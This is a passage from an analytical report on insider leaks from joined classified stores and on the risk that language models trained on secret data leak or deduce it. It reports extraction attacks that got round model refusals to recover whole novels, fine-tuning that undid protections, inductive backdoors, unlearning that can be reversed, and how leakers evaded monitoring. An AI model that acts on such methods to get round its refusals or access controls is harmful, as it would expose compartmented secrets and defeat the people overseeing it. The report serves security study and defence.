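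Hanssen used the system to draw inferences as well as to copy documents. He identified the suspect in one counterespionage case from its file. He then learned that the FBI had removed its listening devices from the suspect's home, saw that nobody had added new documents, and concluded that the case had closed and that investigators might turn to him. Restricted files helped him too, because agents often described their contents in an unrestricted summary field. Some restricted documents were also copied in an administrative file that anybody could read.

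Hanssen searched for his own name, his home address, the code names of espionage investigations and the places where he left packages for his handlers. The system recorded every search, but nobody read the logs. He later said that monitoring would have changed how he used the system and might have prevented some of the disclosures. A convicted spy has little reason to be exact, but the claim is plausible because he was clearly checking for signs that someone had noticed him.

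Over 22 years, Robert Hanssen took about 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes, much of which did not come from a shared store. He photographed one Top Secret volume, for example, in the back seat of his car. The Webster Commission blamed his use of the case-file system for the execution or imprisonment of several sources, but the executions it describes individually followed betrayals in the 1980s, before the system existed. The FBI's New York office provides better evidence of what the system added.

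In 1995, agents in the FBI's New York office tested the system before its release. They gave an ordinary account to an intern from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opened several restricted files in one afternoon. The agents also worried that unrestricted files, read together, "might create complete pictures" that should not circulate throughout the FBI. So they broke the rules and kept most of their national security files out of the system. When the FBI later assessed the damage, the Russian units in its Washington office had lost many sources. New York had two sources in jeopardy, both because colleagues elsewhere had uploaded information from its paper documents.

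This is the closest thing in the public record to a controlled comparison of joined and separate stores. The comparison is imperfect because the two offices ran different sources and Hanssen knew Washington's programmes well enough to search for them. The evidence from the two New York sources is harder to dismiss, because they were safe until someone put their details into the shared system.

New York's caution had drawbacks. Agents who distrusted the system built private databases that no security officer supervised, and investigators stopped asking other offices for help with leads. After the 2001 attacks, agents investigating the hijackers complained that restrictions kept them from relevant files. On 10 October 2001, less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI removed the default restrictions from about 19 types of case, including international terrorism, and gave staff less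 than a day to ask for exceptions. This opened information from secret surveillance warrants to most of the bureau. The Webster Commission accepted that the change might be defensible but said it was practically irreversible, since nobody could easily tell which files held the sensitive material or who had already read them.

### The diplomatic cables

SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret work, grew out of the same wish for speed. It dates from the mid-1990s and by 2011 connected about 2,000 sites and 400,000 to 500,000 of the department's users, according to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), the Pentagon's account of the theft to Congress. The State Department contributed Net Centric Diplomacy, a database of diplomatic cables that a writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) dated to 2006. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had asked for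 the database and paid for it.

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst with a brigade in eastern Baghdad. *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*, transcribed by the journalist O'Brien (2013), records how she described her work at the hearing where she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. Manning had unlimited access to two databases of battlefield reports, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan, and said that her superiors expected analysts to look "anywhere and everywhere" for information. The Iraq reports were part of her job, and the Afghan ones had been while her unit was preparing to go to Afghanistan, but cables about Iceland were not.

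The theft began with routine backups, which analysts made because the network was slow and often failed. In late 2009 and early 2010 Manning exported the battlefield reports a month at a time while doing other tasks, compressed them to fit on one disc and left the disc, correctly labelled, in the open. She later copied them for WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, and also sent it a video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad and files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Between 28 March and 9 April 2010 she downloaded the State Department's cables in the background using Wget, a free program that follows a list of links.

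The program copied about 250,000 cables at an average of some 19,000 a day, or 13 a minute, faster than any analyst could read. At that rate, an alarm set at 1,000 cables a day would have gone off in the second hour. A limit on each user's total would also have worked, if enforced.

Patrick Kennedy, the under secretary of state for management, told the senators that his department could not decide which soldier should read which cable, so it left that to the agency receiving them. The Pentagon had put no password on the database. Its monitoring software covered about 40 per cent of machines in the continental United States and none in the war zone, where commanders had chosen speed. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, acknowledged that they had taken a risk. The State Department's server did log each request, including the user's network address, the time and whether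 the file arrived, as an official explained in the court exhibit *PE 162A*. Prosecutors could use such records afterwards, but logging the requests did not stop any of them.

A figure from Kennedy suggests how much the joined store mattered. While the database held 250,000 cables, his department had sent 2.4 million to other agencies through its older system, which delivers cables by the subjects each agency has requested. Manning took the set that was stored in one place with a search page. The older system could also leak, but a thief would have had to collect cables from many inboxes.

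The harm from the cables' disclosure is harder to assess. Manning, who as a defendant had reason to minimize it, argued that single battlefield reports lost their sensitivity within about three days and that the cables were embarrassing rather than damaging. Kennedy reported that some foreign governments had become less willing to confide in American diplomats. At the sentencing, the general who had led the Pentagon's review testified that he knew of nobody killed in reprisal for appearing in the files. The loss of trust probably did depend on scale, because a leak of a quarter of a million cables gave every foreign minister reason to doubt that confidences would be kept, whereas a few cables would have embarrassed only a few embassies. A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

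### The people who run the systems

Edward Snowden's job gave him even less reason to read what he took. He worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, mostly as a systems administrator. Administrators have to move, copy and repair files, and the accounts that let them do this usually let them read the files too. An AI system with access to every file would be in the same position. In June 2013 Snowden gave journalists a large collection of documents on American and British surveillance, which he had copied in bulk and carried out on portable storage.

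The number of documents Snowden took is still in dispute. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates 1.5 million. Snowden has said that officials counted everything he touched and that he took far fewer. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said in 2013 that journalists had received between 50,000 and 200,000 documents. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said a year later that Snowden might have taken less than officials first thought.

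Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, wrote in an article carried by Common Dreams (2016) that the committee's work was one-sided and contemptuous of fact. He had a stake in the matter, as did the committee, which was writing against a pardon campaign. The numbers also measure different things, since a program can open a file without copying it, and a thief can copy a file without passing it on.

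An agency that can't tell which files an insider copied has to act as though the insider took everything they could access. After the Hanssen breach, the FBI withdrew sources and ended technical programmes without knowing which of the thousands of files he opened had reached Moscow. The damage from a breach therefore depends on what the insider could access as well as what they took, so joining stores increases it even when the insider copies only selected files.

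Snowden, a contractor whom no British official had vetted, also took secret documents that Britain had shared with the United States. The British government said that computer drives seized in August 2013 from David Miranda, the partner of another of the journalists, held about 58,000 of them.

Jack Teixeira maintained the communications network for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a job that gave him a Top Secret clearance and an account on JWICS, the top-secret network. Starting in 2022, he shared classified material with a chat group on Discord, a messaging service, first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of printed pages. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21.

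Many of the pages were briefing slides for senior commanders, which combined reports from several agencies on the war in Ukraine and other subjects. Military analysts had already pieced the information together, which Hanssen had to do himself. A finished summary is compact and easy to print, and anyone who can open it, including a network technician, can see the combined information.

In a December 2023 report, the Air Force inspector general put the main blame on Teixeira but also found failures in his unit. Supervisors had encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand the purpose of their work, which exposed them to secrets they didn't need. The unit had no controls on printing. People on the night shift could be alone for hours. Some colleagues knew of as many as four occasions on which Teixeira had shown a suspicious interest in intelligence, and a few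 deliberately did not report all they knew, in part because they feared that security officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Like Hanssen, Teixeira used the store to check on himself. On the day newspapers first reported the disclosures, he searched it for the word "leak". He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

### What one person can carry

Nathan Laatsch, a 28-year-old computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked in its insider threat division, which looks for employees who might steal secrets. The FBI arrested him in May 2025. According to the charging papers, he had written to a friendly foreign government offering classified information because he disagreed with the Trump administration, and an FBI agent posing as its representative replied. Over about three days, Laatsch copied material by hand onto a notepad and carried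 the pages out in his clothing. He typed them up at home and left them on a thumb drive in a Virginia park.

Software that watches for large downloads, printing or portable drives can't detect handwritten notes, and someone in Laatsch's division could be expected to know that. Copying by hand also limited how much he could take, and the drive held a handful of typed documents. But the agency's shared systems let him look through far more than he could copy and choose what he thought a foreign government would value.

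Ana Montes's case shows how much a person can steal using memory alone. Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest on 21 September 2001. She memorised the important points of documents at work, typed them up at home in the evenings, and passed encrypted disks to her handlers. The information she gave away included the identities of four American intelligence officers. She served more than 20 years in prison.

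If Montes had written up one page every working day, 230 days a year, she would have produced 3,680 pages in 16 years. Manning's download program fetched that many cables in under five hours. But Montes chose every line, and she used her position to shape what the American government believed about Cuba. Most public accounts of these cases count pages, which would make her the least important spy in this group. That is almost certainly wrong.

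Her case also shows the limits of separation. Most of what she betrayed was material her job required, so even a perfect need-to-know system would have given her access to it. She was useful to Havana because she had brought together so much information on one subject. An agency can't keep that information from its best analyst without losing the analysis.

| Insider and job | Reach, and how much the job required | What was taken, and how | Control that failed | What joining stores added |
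|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, FBI liaison officer | Case files from across the FBI; needed few | About 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes over 22 years, by copying, printing and downloading | Agents left files open; nobody read the search logs | In his last period, access to other offices' sources from one desk |
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst in Iraq | Much of the Secret network; needed the Iraq reports | Hundreds of thousands of reports and about 250,000 cables, on discs | No password on the cables; no monitoring in the war zone | Worldwide diplomatic reporting in one searchable place |
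| Edward Snowden, NSA systems administrator | An administrator's account; needed to maintain files, rarely to read them | Disputed, up to an estimated 1.5 million documents, on portable storage | One administrator could copy in bulk alone | British secrets as well as American ones |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard technician | The top-secret network; needed to maintain it | Hundreds of pages, retyped or printed and photographed | No printing controls; colleagues did not report him | Summaries that already combined several agencies' reports |
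| Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency computer specialist | Top-secret systems; needed some for his work | A few documents, copied by hand | Monitoring could not see handwriting | A wide choice of what to copy |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency analyst | Intelligence on Cuba; needed most of it | Sixteen years of reports, largely from memory | Colleagues' early suspicions led nowhere | Probably little |

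### Whether the reforms worked

The Pentagon's quickest response to Manning was to stop people copying files onto discs and drives. By March 2011 it had disabled such copying on about 88 per cent of SIPRNet machines and required two people for it on the rest, according to Takai and Ferguson. No theft from the Secret network as large as Manning's seems to have become public since, but the copying restrictions can't be the whole reason, because the State Department removed its cables from the network in the same months.

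Limiting what each person could read was harder. The Pentagon gave its SIPRNet users smart cards so that systems could identify them and, in time, show them only the records suited to their roles. Lieberman, the committee's chairman, presumed that such a system would have kept most of the material from Manning. Takai and Ferguson were less hopeful. They thought it could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but Manning was a general intelligence analyst, and they thought someone in that role would still need "enormous amounts of data".

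*Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011) describes another possibility, a database in which cleared staff could search for cables but see only details such as the subject line. They would then request the full text through their own agency. The 9/11 Commission had proposed something similar. This design would have stopped Manning's program, which needed the text, but it might have helped Hanssen, who found the open summaries of closed files "very revealing".

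President Obama's Executive Order 13587 of October 2011 required such measures across the government. Every agency that runs or uses classified networks had to name a senior official responsible for both sharing and protecting information, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and assess its own compliance. A task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence set common standards, which from 2012 included monitoring what staff do on classified networks. Officials quoted by the Markle Foundation said the order sped up work already under way, including limits on removable media. The foundation's task force had urged the government not to respond to WikiLeaks by sharing less, and the order largely followed that advice.

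Audits suggest that agencies carried out these changes unevenly. The FBI's new security chief told Congress in 2002 that the bureau had improved its computer auditing after Hanssen, but GCN (2007), a government technology magazine, reported that Justice Department auditors gave the bureau's reforms mixed reviews. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that only three of the six parts of the Defense Department it examined had worked out what normal computer use looked like, which monitoring software needs in order to recognise abnormal use.

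After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the NSA had the strongest reason to tighten its controls on privileged users, the people with accounts like his. The DOD Office of Inspector General (2016) found those controls incomplete. Auditors checked seven of about 40 security measures and found that the agency had fully carried out four, including two-person entry to machine rooms and stronger logins for administrators (Government Executive, 2017). It had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorised to transfer data, and it did not fully monitor what privileged users did. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who pointed out that the NSA lacked solid records of how many such people it had employed, so nobody could confirm a reduction. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, kept taking files home until his arrest in August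 2016.

The later thefts in the table were much smaller than those of 2010 and 2013, and the methods became more laborious, from automatic downloading to printing and then to handwriting. That is what one would expect if controls on bulk copying were working. But there are only two later cases, and neither man needed a quarter of a million files for his purpose. Teixeira was trying to impress a few friends, and Laatsch was courting a foreign government.

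Monitoring has a weaker record of catching people. A Russian source exposed Hanssen, an online acquaintance reported Manning, and Snowden named himself. Journalists and the FBI traced Teixeira's pages after they spread across the internet. A tip started the case against Laatsch, and suspicion of Montes grew from a colleague's report and evidence of an unidentified Cuban spy. As far as the public record shows, none of them was first exposed by software monitoring a store. Monitoring may still deter people. Pentagon officials told senators, in answers published by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), that simply knowing about the monitoring discouraged misconduct, but they offered no figures.

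The programmes also created a new store of sensitive data. After Hanssen, the Justice Department wanted the FBI to build one repository of troubling information about its employees, combining health and financial records with security violations. GCN reported in 2007 that the FBI had not yet built it. Such a file would help the FBI catch spies, but it would be just as useful to a foreign service deciding whom to approach. Laatsch's job shows that the people guarding such files can also betray their employer.

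### Caught insiders and the rest

All of these cases became public because somebody was caught or confessed. The government knew nothing of Hanssen's first period of spying until he described it after his arrest, twenty years later. Someone who memorises a few facts a week is less likely to be discovered than someone who steals in bulk and publishes, so the known cases probably overstate the share of thefts that depended on joined stores.

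It also can't show how often people with access betray it. The Webster Commission cited a count of 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999, or about 4.4 a year. If three million people held clearances, that is about 1.5 convictions per million people a year. On a network with 450,000 users, the same rate would produce one convicted spy every 18 months. If the authorities caught only one in ten, the network would gain six or seven spies a year. The public record doesn't rule out either figure.

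In the ten-store example, merging the files and admitting every reader raised the average loss nearly tenfold, and it would do so for any small chance of theft. An official choosing between two designs for the same staff can therefore use that ratio without knowing how many of them are spies, provided that the design doesn't change people's behaviour. It might, because people may be more tempted to steal from a bigger store, or less willing to steal from one that is closely monitored.

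Deciding whether to join the stores at all requires the actual rate of insider theft and a comparable figure for what sharing prevents. Neither is available. Agencies seldom disclose plots that shared records helped stop, and the senators who defended sharing in 2011 could name only a few.

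## Sensitive data learned in training

Hanssen and Manning copied files that an administrator could have locked. When an agency trains a model on such files, their contents go into the model's weights, where nobody can restrict access to individual reports. A person who can question the model may then extract material from files they were never allowed to open.

### How training leaves a record in the weights

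A language model processes text as tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of error in training, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows.

Suppose a secret report states that a firm called Delmar makes the valves for a submarine called Heron. Before training on the report, a model given the words "the valves for Heron come from" might assign "Delmar" a probability of 0.001 (treating the name as one token), a loss of about 6.9. The training software then adjusts each of the model's billions of weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many steps the probability might reach 0.5, a loss of about 0.7. Anyone who gives the model those opening words will then get the firm's name about half the time.

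The model can produce the name "Delmar" because training on the report made small changes to a great many weights, which also help produce grammar, arithmetic and unrelated facts. An administrator can close a folder to one reader without affecting other readers, because the folder has its own place on a disk. To do the same in a model, the administrator would have to find the weights that the report changed and switch them off for that reader. Nearly all of them changed, and the reader needs nearly all of them for other answers. Deleting the report from the disk does not change the weights.

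Models do not memorise everything they are trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits of data per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could then hold at most 28.8 billion bits, which is 9.6 million pages of English if a page has 3,000 characters and each character takes about one bit after good compression. Text from the web already takes up much of that space. A model of that size could not memorise the Defense Department's backlog of 140 million pages, but nobody chooses which pages it keeps, and a page's secrecy does not affect whether it is kept.

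### The label a trained model needs

Anyone who questions a model may receive anything it learned in training, so the model must be classified at the highest level of any training document and carry the compartments of all of them. For example, if an agency trains a model on a Secret report from compartment A and a Top Secret report from compartment B, only people with a Top Secret clearance and access to both compartments should use it.

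Few people would be cleared for every compartment used in training. Suppose ten compartments each admit 100 of an agency's 1,000 staff. If the lists were independent, the expected number of people on all ten would be 1,000 × 0.1^10, or practically zero. Real lists overlap, and a handful of senior officials may be on every one, but they are not the analysts who would gain most from the model. If the agency admits those analysts anyway, "compartmentalization goes out the window", as Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI infrastructure company Unstructured, told German. Raymond imagined an Iraq analyst asking for the real names of every American source in some Asian county. His company sells an alternative to training, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

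Even this label is a minimum, because a model may infer something more sensitive than anything it was trained on. A Canisius University blog post gives the example of a model trained on reports of troop movements, sensor readings from the same area and the sensor's technical manual. The model might connect them in a way that deserves a higher label than any of the three. The post considers using a Top Secret model to check each answer from a Secret one. But if the checker ever flagged an answer as Top Secret, that would mean the Secret model itself contained Top Secret information, and its operators would have to take it offline and clean the machines.

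### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models on classified networks could process such data but could not be trained on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier training contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. The new plan would put material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights of a language model for the first time.

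The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, where the department would pair a copy of a company's model with the secret data. The department would remain the only owner of the data, and company staff would see it rarely, and only with a clearance. The official said the department would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports who would own the trained copy, which would hold traces of the data.

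Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that leakage between departments was a harder problem than a leak to the public, since the military would use its own versions of the models. If the whole Pentagon used one model, staff could get information from it that they weren't cleared to see. Accredited buildings and cleared engineers keep outsiders away, but they don't prevent this kind of internal leak.

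Neither the department nor any company appears to have announced that such training has begun. In April an official told German that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but would not discuss timing or software design. The department's May agreements with eight companies concern the use of models, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some companies were still finalising the details. Senator Warren complained in a letter of 6 July that the department had released almost no details of the contracts (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

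Other developments are consistent with the plan but do not confirm it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models for military and intelligence work and to build high-security computing centres faster, but it describes those centres as places to run models and does not mention training on secrets. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for compartmented information. Such facilities could be used either to run models or to train them on secrets.

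*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that all provide for a two-way exchange of information. The companies can receive sensitive material such as test datasets and mission briefings. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract calls for "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", though OpenAI says this version was a draft. The same heading appears in the February 2026 contract for classified networks, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. "Refinement" could mean further training, or it could mean adjusting instructions and filters.

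The position is clearer for unclassified use. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the military's ChatGPT keeps users' data within its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on that data. Ukraine has been more open than the United States about training on military data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a secure environment called the Dataroom, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their algorithms.

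### How much text models memorise

Researchers measure memorisation mostly by trying to extract training text from a model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, picked the 1,800 that looked most like memorised text, and confirmed that 604 of them were. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some had appeared on only one web page in the training data.

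A later study by Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), tested whether models given the opening of a training passage would continue it word for word. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. The share grew with model size, the length of the opening and the number of times a passage appeared in the data. The effect of length should worry an agency, because an insider who already has the first page of a report is better placed to extract the second.

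Language models reproduce repeated passages disproportionately often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in training about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps a great deal, but it is less effective against a fact that many documents state in different words. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and on questions about some of them. The models correctly answered about one in ten questions about the remaining people when each biography had one wording, and more than nine in ten when each had several. An intelligence service restates its most important facts in cables, assessments and briefing slides, so its documents resemble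 the biographies with several wordings.

Large models can retain whole books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. It had memorised almost nothing of many obscure books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*, asking each one to continue the novel from its opening:

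| Model | Share of the novel recovered almost word for word | Did the researchers have to get round its refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to go on |

The web contains many copies of Harry Potter and ideally none of a classified report, so these rates are a poor guide to how much of an agency's archive a model would reproduce. They do suggest that a model may still store text it refuses to reproduce. GPT-4.1's low rate may mean that it memorised less, or only that it stopped generating the text.

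*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to suspect that some models retain training data they have stopped reproducing. The researchers fine-tuned commercial models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books that were not in those examples. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work led models to reproduce text by other writers. An ordinary update to an agency's model, made for an innocent purpose, could therefore undo protections that had passed testing in an earlier version.

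Records added in fine-tuning can also change which other records a model memorises. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that adding personal details to the training data could make a model memorise up to about 7.5 times as many of the other details. Removing some details could lead it to memorise others that it had not reproduced before. An agency that tested a model after training it on one compartment would therefore have to test for that compartment's data again after adding the next.

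### Deducing what no document states

Extraction studies look for text that was in the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, tested whether a model could learn a fact that none of its training documents stated.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many short statements, each giving only the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a code name, such as "City 50337" for Paris. A single distance narrows the location only to a circle, for example all the points 2,250 kilometres from Istanbul. A distance from a second city generally narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which one is right. The researchers did not tell the models that the task was to identify the places, and no document contained the answer.

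The researchers then asked the models ordinary questions about City 50337, such as which country it is in, without showing them the distances or letting them reason in writing before answering. The models could identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer further questions. They had combined the statements during training, and the result was stored in their weights.

Other tasks used the same design. A model trained only on the results of single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and one trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function could write the function's definition. Fine-tuned models generally did better than the same models given the examples in context instead. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5, but both became unreliable as the hidden structure grew more complex.

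The task was much easier than working from a real archive would be. The statements were accurate, numerous and all attached to one label, while a secret base might appear under three nicknames in a few dozen reports. The models also needed Paris's location, which they had learned from the web. These limitations offer little long-term reassurance, because an archive can be large and newer models have more background knowledge than the two in the study, which are now several generations old.

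Later work has extended this result and partly explained it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) found that in many such experiments, fine-tuning had in effect added a constant vector to the model's internal activations, which steered it towards a general concept. The model may therefore have arrived at "Paris" without doing any geometry. The disclosure would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service either way, but the finding suggests that the ability is narrower than the word "deduction" implies.

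In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner's music. Like the pieces in a mosaic claim, each detail was harmless and none was enough on its own to identify him, so an official reviewing them one at a time would have passed them all. A model fine-tuned on the full set took on Hitler's persona and views.

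The submarine's valve is a different problem because it depends on a chain of two facts, one in the ledger and one in the staff list. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) tested such chains in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by teaching models invented facts in separate documents. The models failed to join two newly learned facts when they had to answer immediately, but could succeed when one of the facts was common knowledge from their original training. Writing out the intermediate step also overcomes the difficulty, and current models routinely reason in writing before they answer, so an agency shouldn't rely on this failure. Models are also getting better at joining facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions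 about well-known facts this way.

Models make false connections in the same way. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a model that learns to associate two ideas will also apply the association where no real link exists. An analyst who asked about Heron might get the name of a firm that only resembled the right one. Such errors would help the agency by making the leaked information less reliable, but they could also send an investigator after the wrong supplier.

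These results undermine the most obvious precaution of removing every document that states the secret before training. Someone could delete every page that gives the location of City 50337 and still train a model that names the city.

### Separate models and separate modules

Training one model for each classification level keeps Top Secret text away from people with a Secret clearance, but it does not protect compartments, because everyone at a level shares a model. Each model could also still make the kind of deductions that Treutlein and colleagues found, so a model trained on all of an agency's Secret files might be able to answer a Top Secret question.

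Training a separate model for each set of compartments would follow the labelling rule exactly. Ten compartments can form 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 sets. No one would hold most of these sets, but an agency whose staff held 40 of them would need 40 models, and would have to retrain about half the models whenever a typical compartment received new files.

Modules offer a cheaper way to do the same thing. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a system that starts with a shared model trained on public data. Each data owner trains an extra module on their own files while the public part stays fixed, so the owners don't have to pool their data. The system combines the modules and sends each piece of text to the ones that suit it. An owner can withdraw a module at any time, and the rest keeps working. In the paper's tests, the combination did better than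 any single module.

*Permissioned LLMs* (2025), by Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues at Oracle, applies a similar idea to access control. The simplest of their three designs trains a small set of extra weights for each protected domain and switches on only those that the user's permissions allow. The second merges these weights for users with several permissions. The third trains a new set on each permitted combination of domains, which brings back the problem of the 1,023 sets. The team also proposed measures of how much better a model answers with the right permission on than off, and tested the designs on five public datasets that stood in for protected ones.

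Switching off a module is the closest a model can come to locking a folder, because the module's weights then take no part in the answer. Modules also limit what a model can deduce by combining compartments. If ten compartments each held the distance from one known point to a secret base, a model trained on all ten could learn the base's location, while each module could learn only a circle on the map. Somebody with permission for three modules might still work out the location, but they could have done so from the documents in those compartments.

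The protection depends on keeping secret data out of the shared part. If engineers later fine-tune the whole system on its users' questions, or merge several modules into one file, the result must carry the labels of all the data that went into it. A module also doesn't protect its contents from people who are allowed to use it. Shi and colleagues recovered less than 1 per cent of the passages they tried to extract from a module trained on mathematical text, and advised owners who wanted a firmer guarantee to train with differential privacy. A compartment's files might be smaller and more repetitive than that text, and so easier for a module to memorise.

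It would be cheaper still to train one model on everything and teach it to refuse questions outside the user's compartments. The book experiments show that refusals are uneven, and the Pentagon may not want more of them. The Intercept found a contract document that described OpenAI's military models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. Commanders have understandable reasons to dislike a model that declines lawful orders, but if only refusals protect a compartment, removing them would remove the compartment too.

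### Adding noise during training

Differentially private training limits what a model can learn from any one passage. The software calculates how each passage would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined changes before updating the weights.

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The privacy loss ε was at most 2 for any single passage of 1,024 tokens. This means that including the passage could change the odds of any training result by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4, apart from a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. Google prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data and found no detectable memorisation. However, VaultGemma performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

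The guarantee weakens as a fact recurs, because the privacy losses from separate passages add up, as they do for separate answers. For a fact that appears in ten passages, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million, which is too large to offer any protection. Google acknowledged that the model could generally supply a fact that many passages mentioned. City 50337 is such a fact, spread over many statements that each reveal almost nothing. Differential privacy would give good protection to a spy's name that appears once in a single cable, but poor protection to the submarine programme that a hundred offices write about.

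An agency could protect a whole compartment as one unit instead of protecting each passage. The noise would then have to hide whether the model was trained on any of the compartment's files. A model that met this standard would give nearly the same answers as one trained without those files, so there would be little point in including them.

### Removing knowledge after training

Agencies sometimes discover that a file was in the wrong place, or that a source is in danger and fewer people should know who the source is. They can delete the record from a document store, but if a model was trained on it, they can try unlearning, which usually means training the model further to steer it away from the unwanted answers while preserving its other abilities.

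Much of the knowledge that these methods remove can be recovered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to preserve the model's general ability. The models still held 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Rounding the weights to lower precision, which engineers often do to save memory, raised the share to 83 per cent. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the rest. Somebody who stole an unlearned model and knew part of a compartment's contents could use the same approach to recover more.

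Engineers also have to specify what a model should unlearn, and deduced facts are hard to list. They could train a model not to connect City 50337 with Paris, but the distances would still be in its weights, and a user could ask for three of them and work out the city.

Separating sensitive knowledge during training seems to work better than removing it afterward. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steered what a model learned from biology articles into a set of weights that they could later delete. Restoring the deleted knowledge took about seven times as many further training steps as it did after a leading unlearning method. The model had only about 250 million weights, so it is unclear how well this would scale.

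The most reliable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the file arrived and train again without it. That takes time and computing power. On a working military system it also takes permission, because the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This would stop a supplier from switching off a commander's tools during a dispute, but it could also delay a supplier from fixing a leak.

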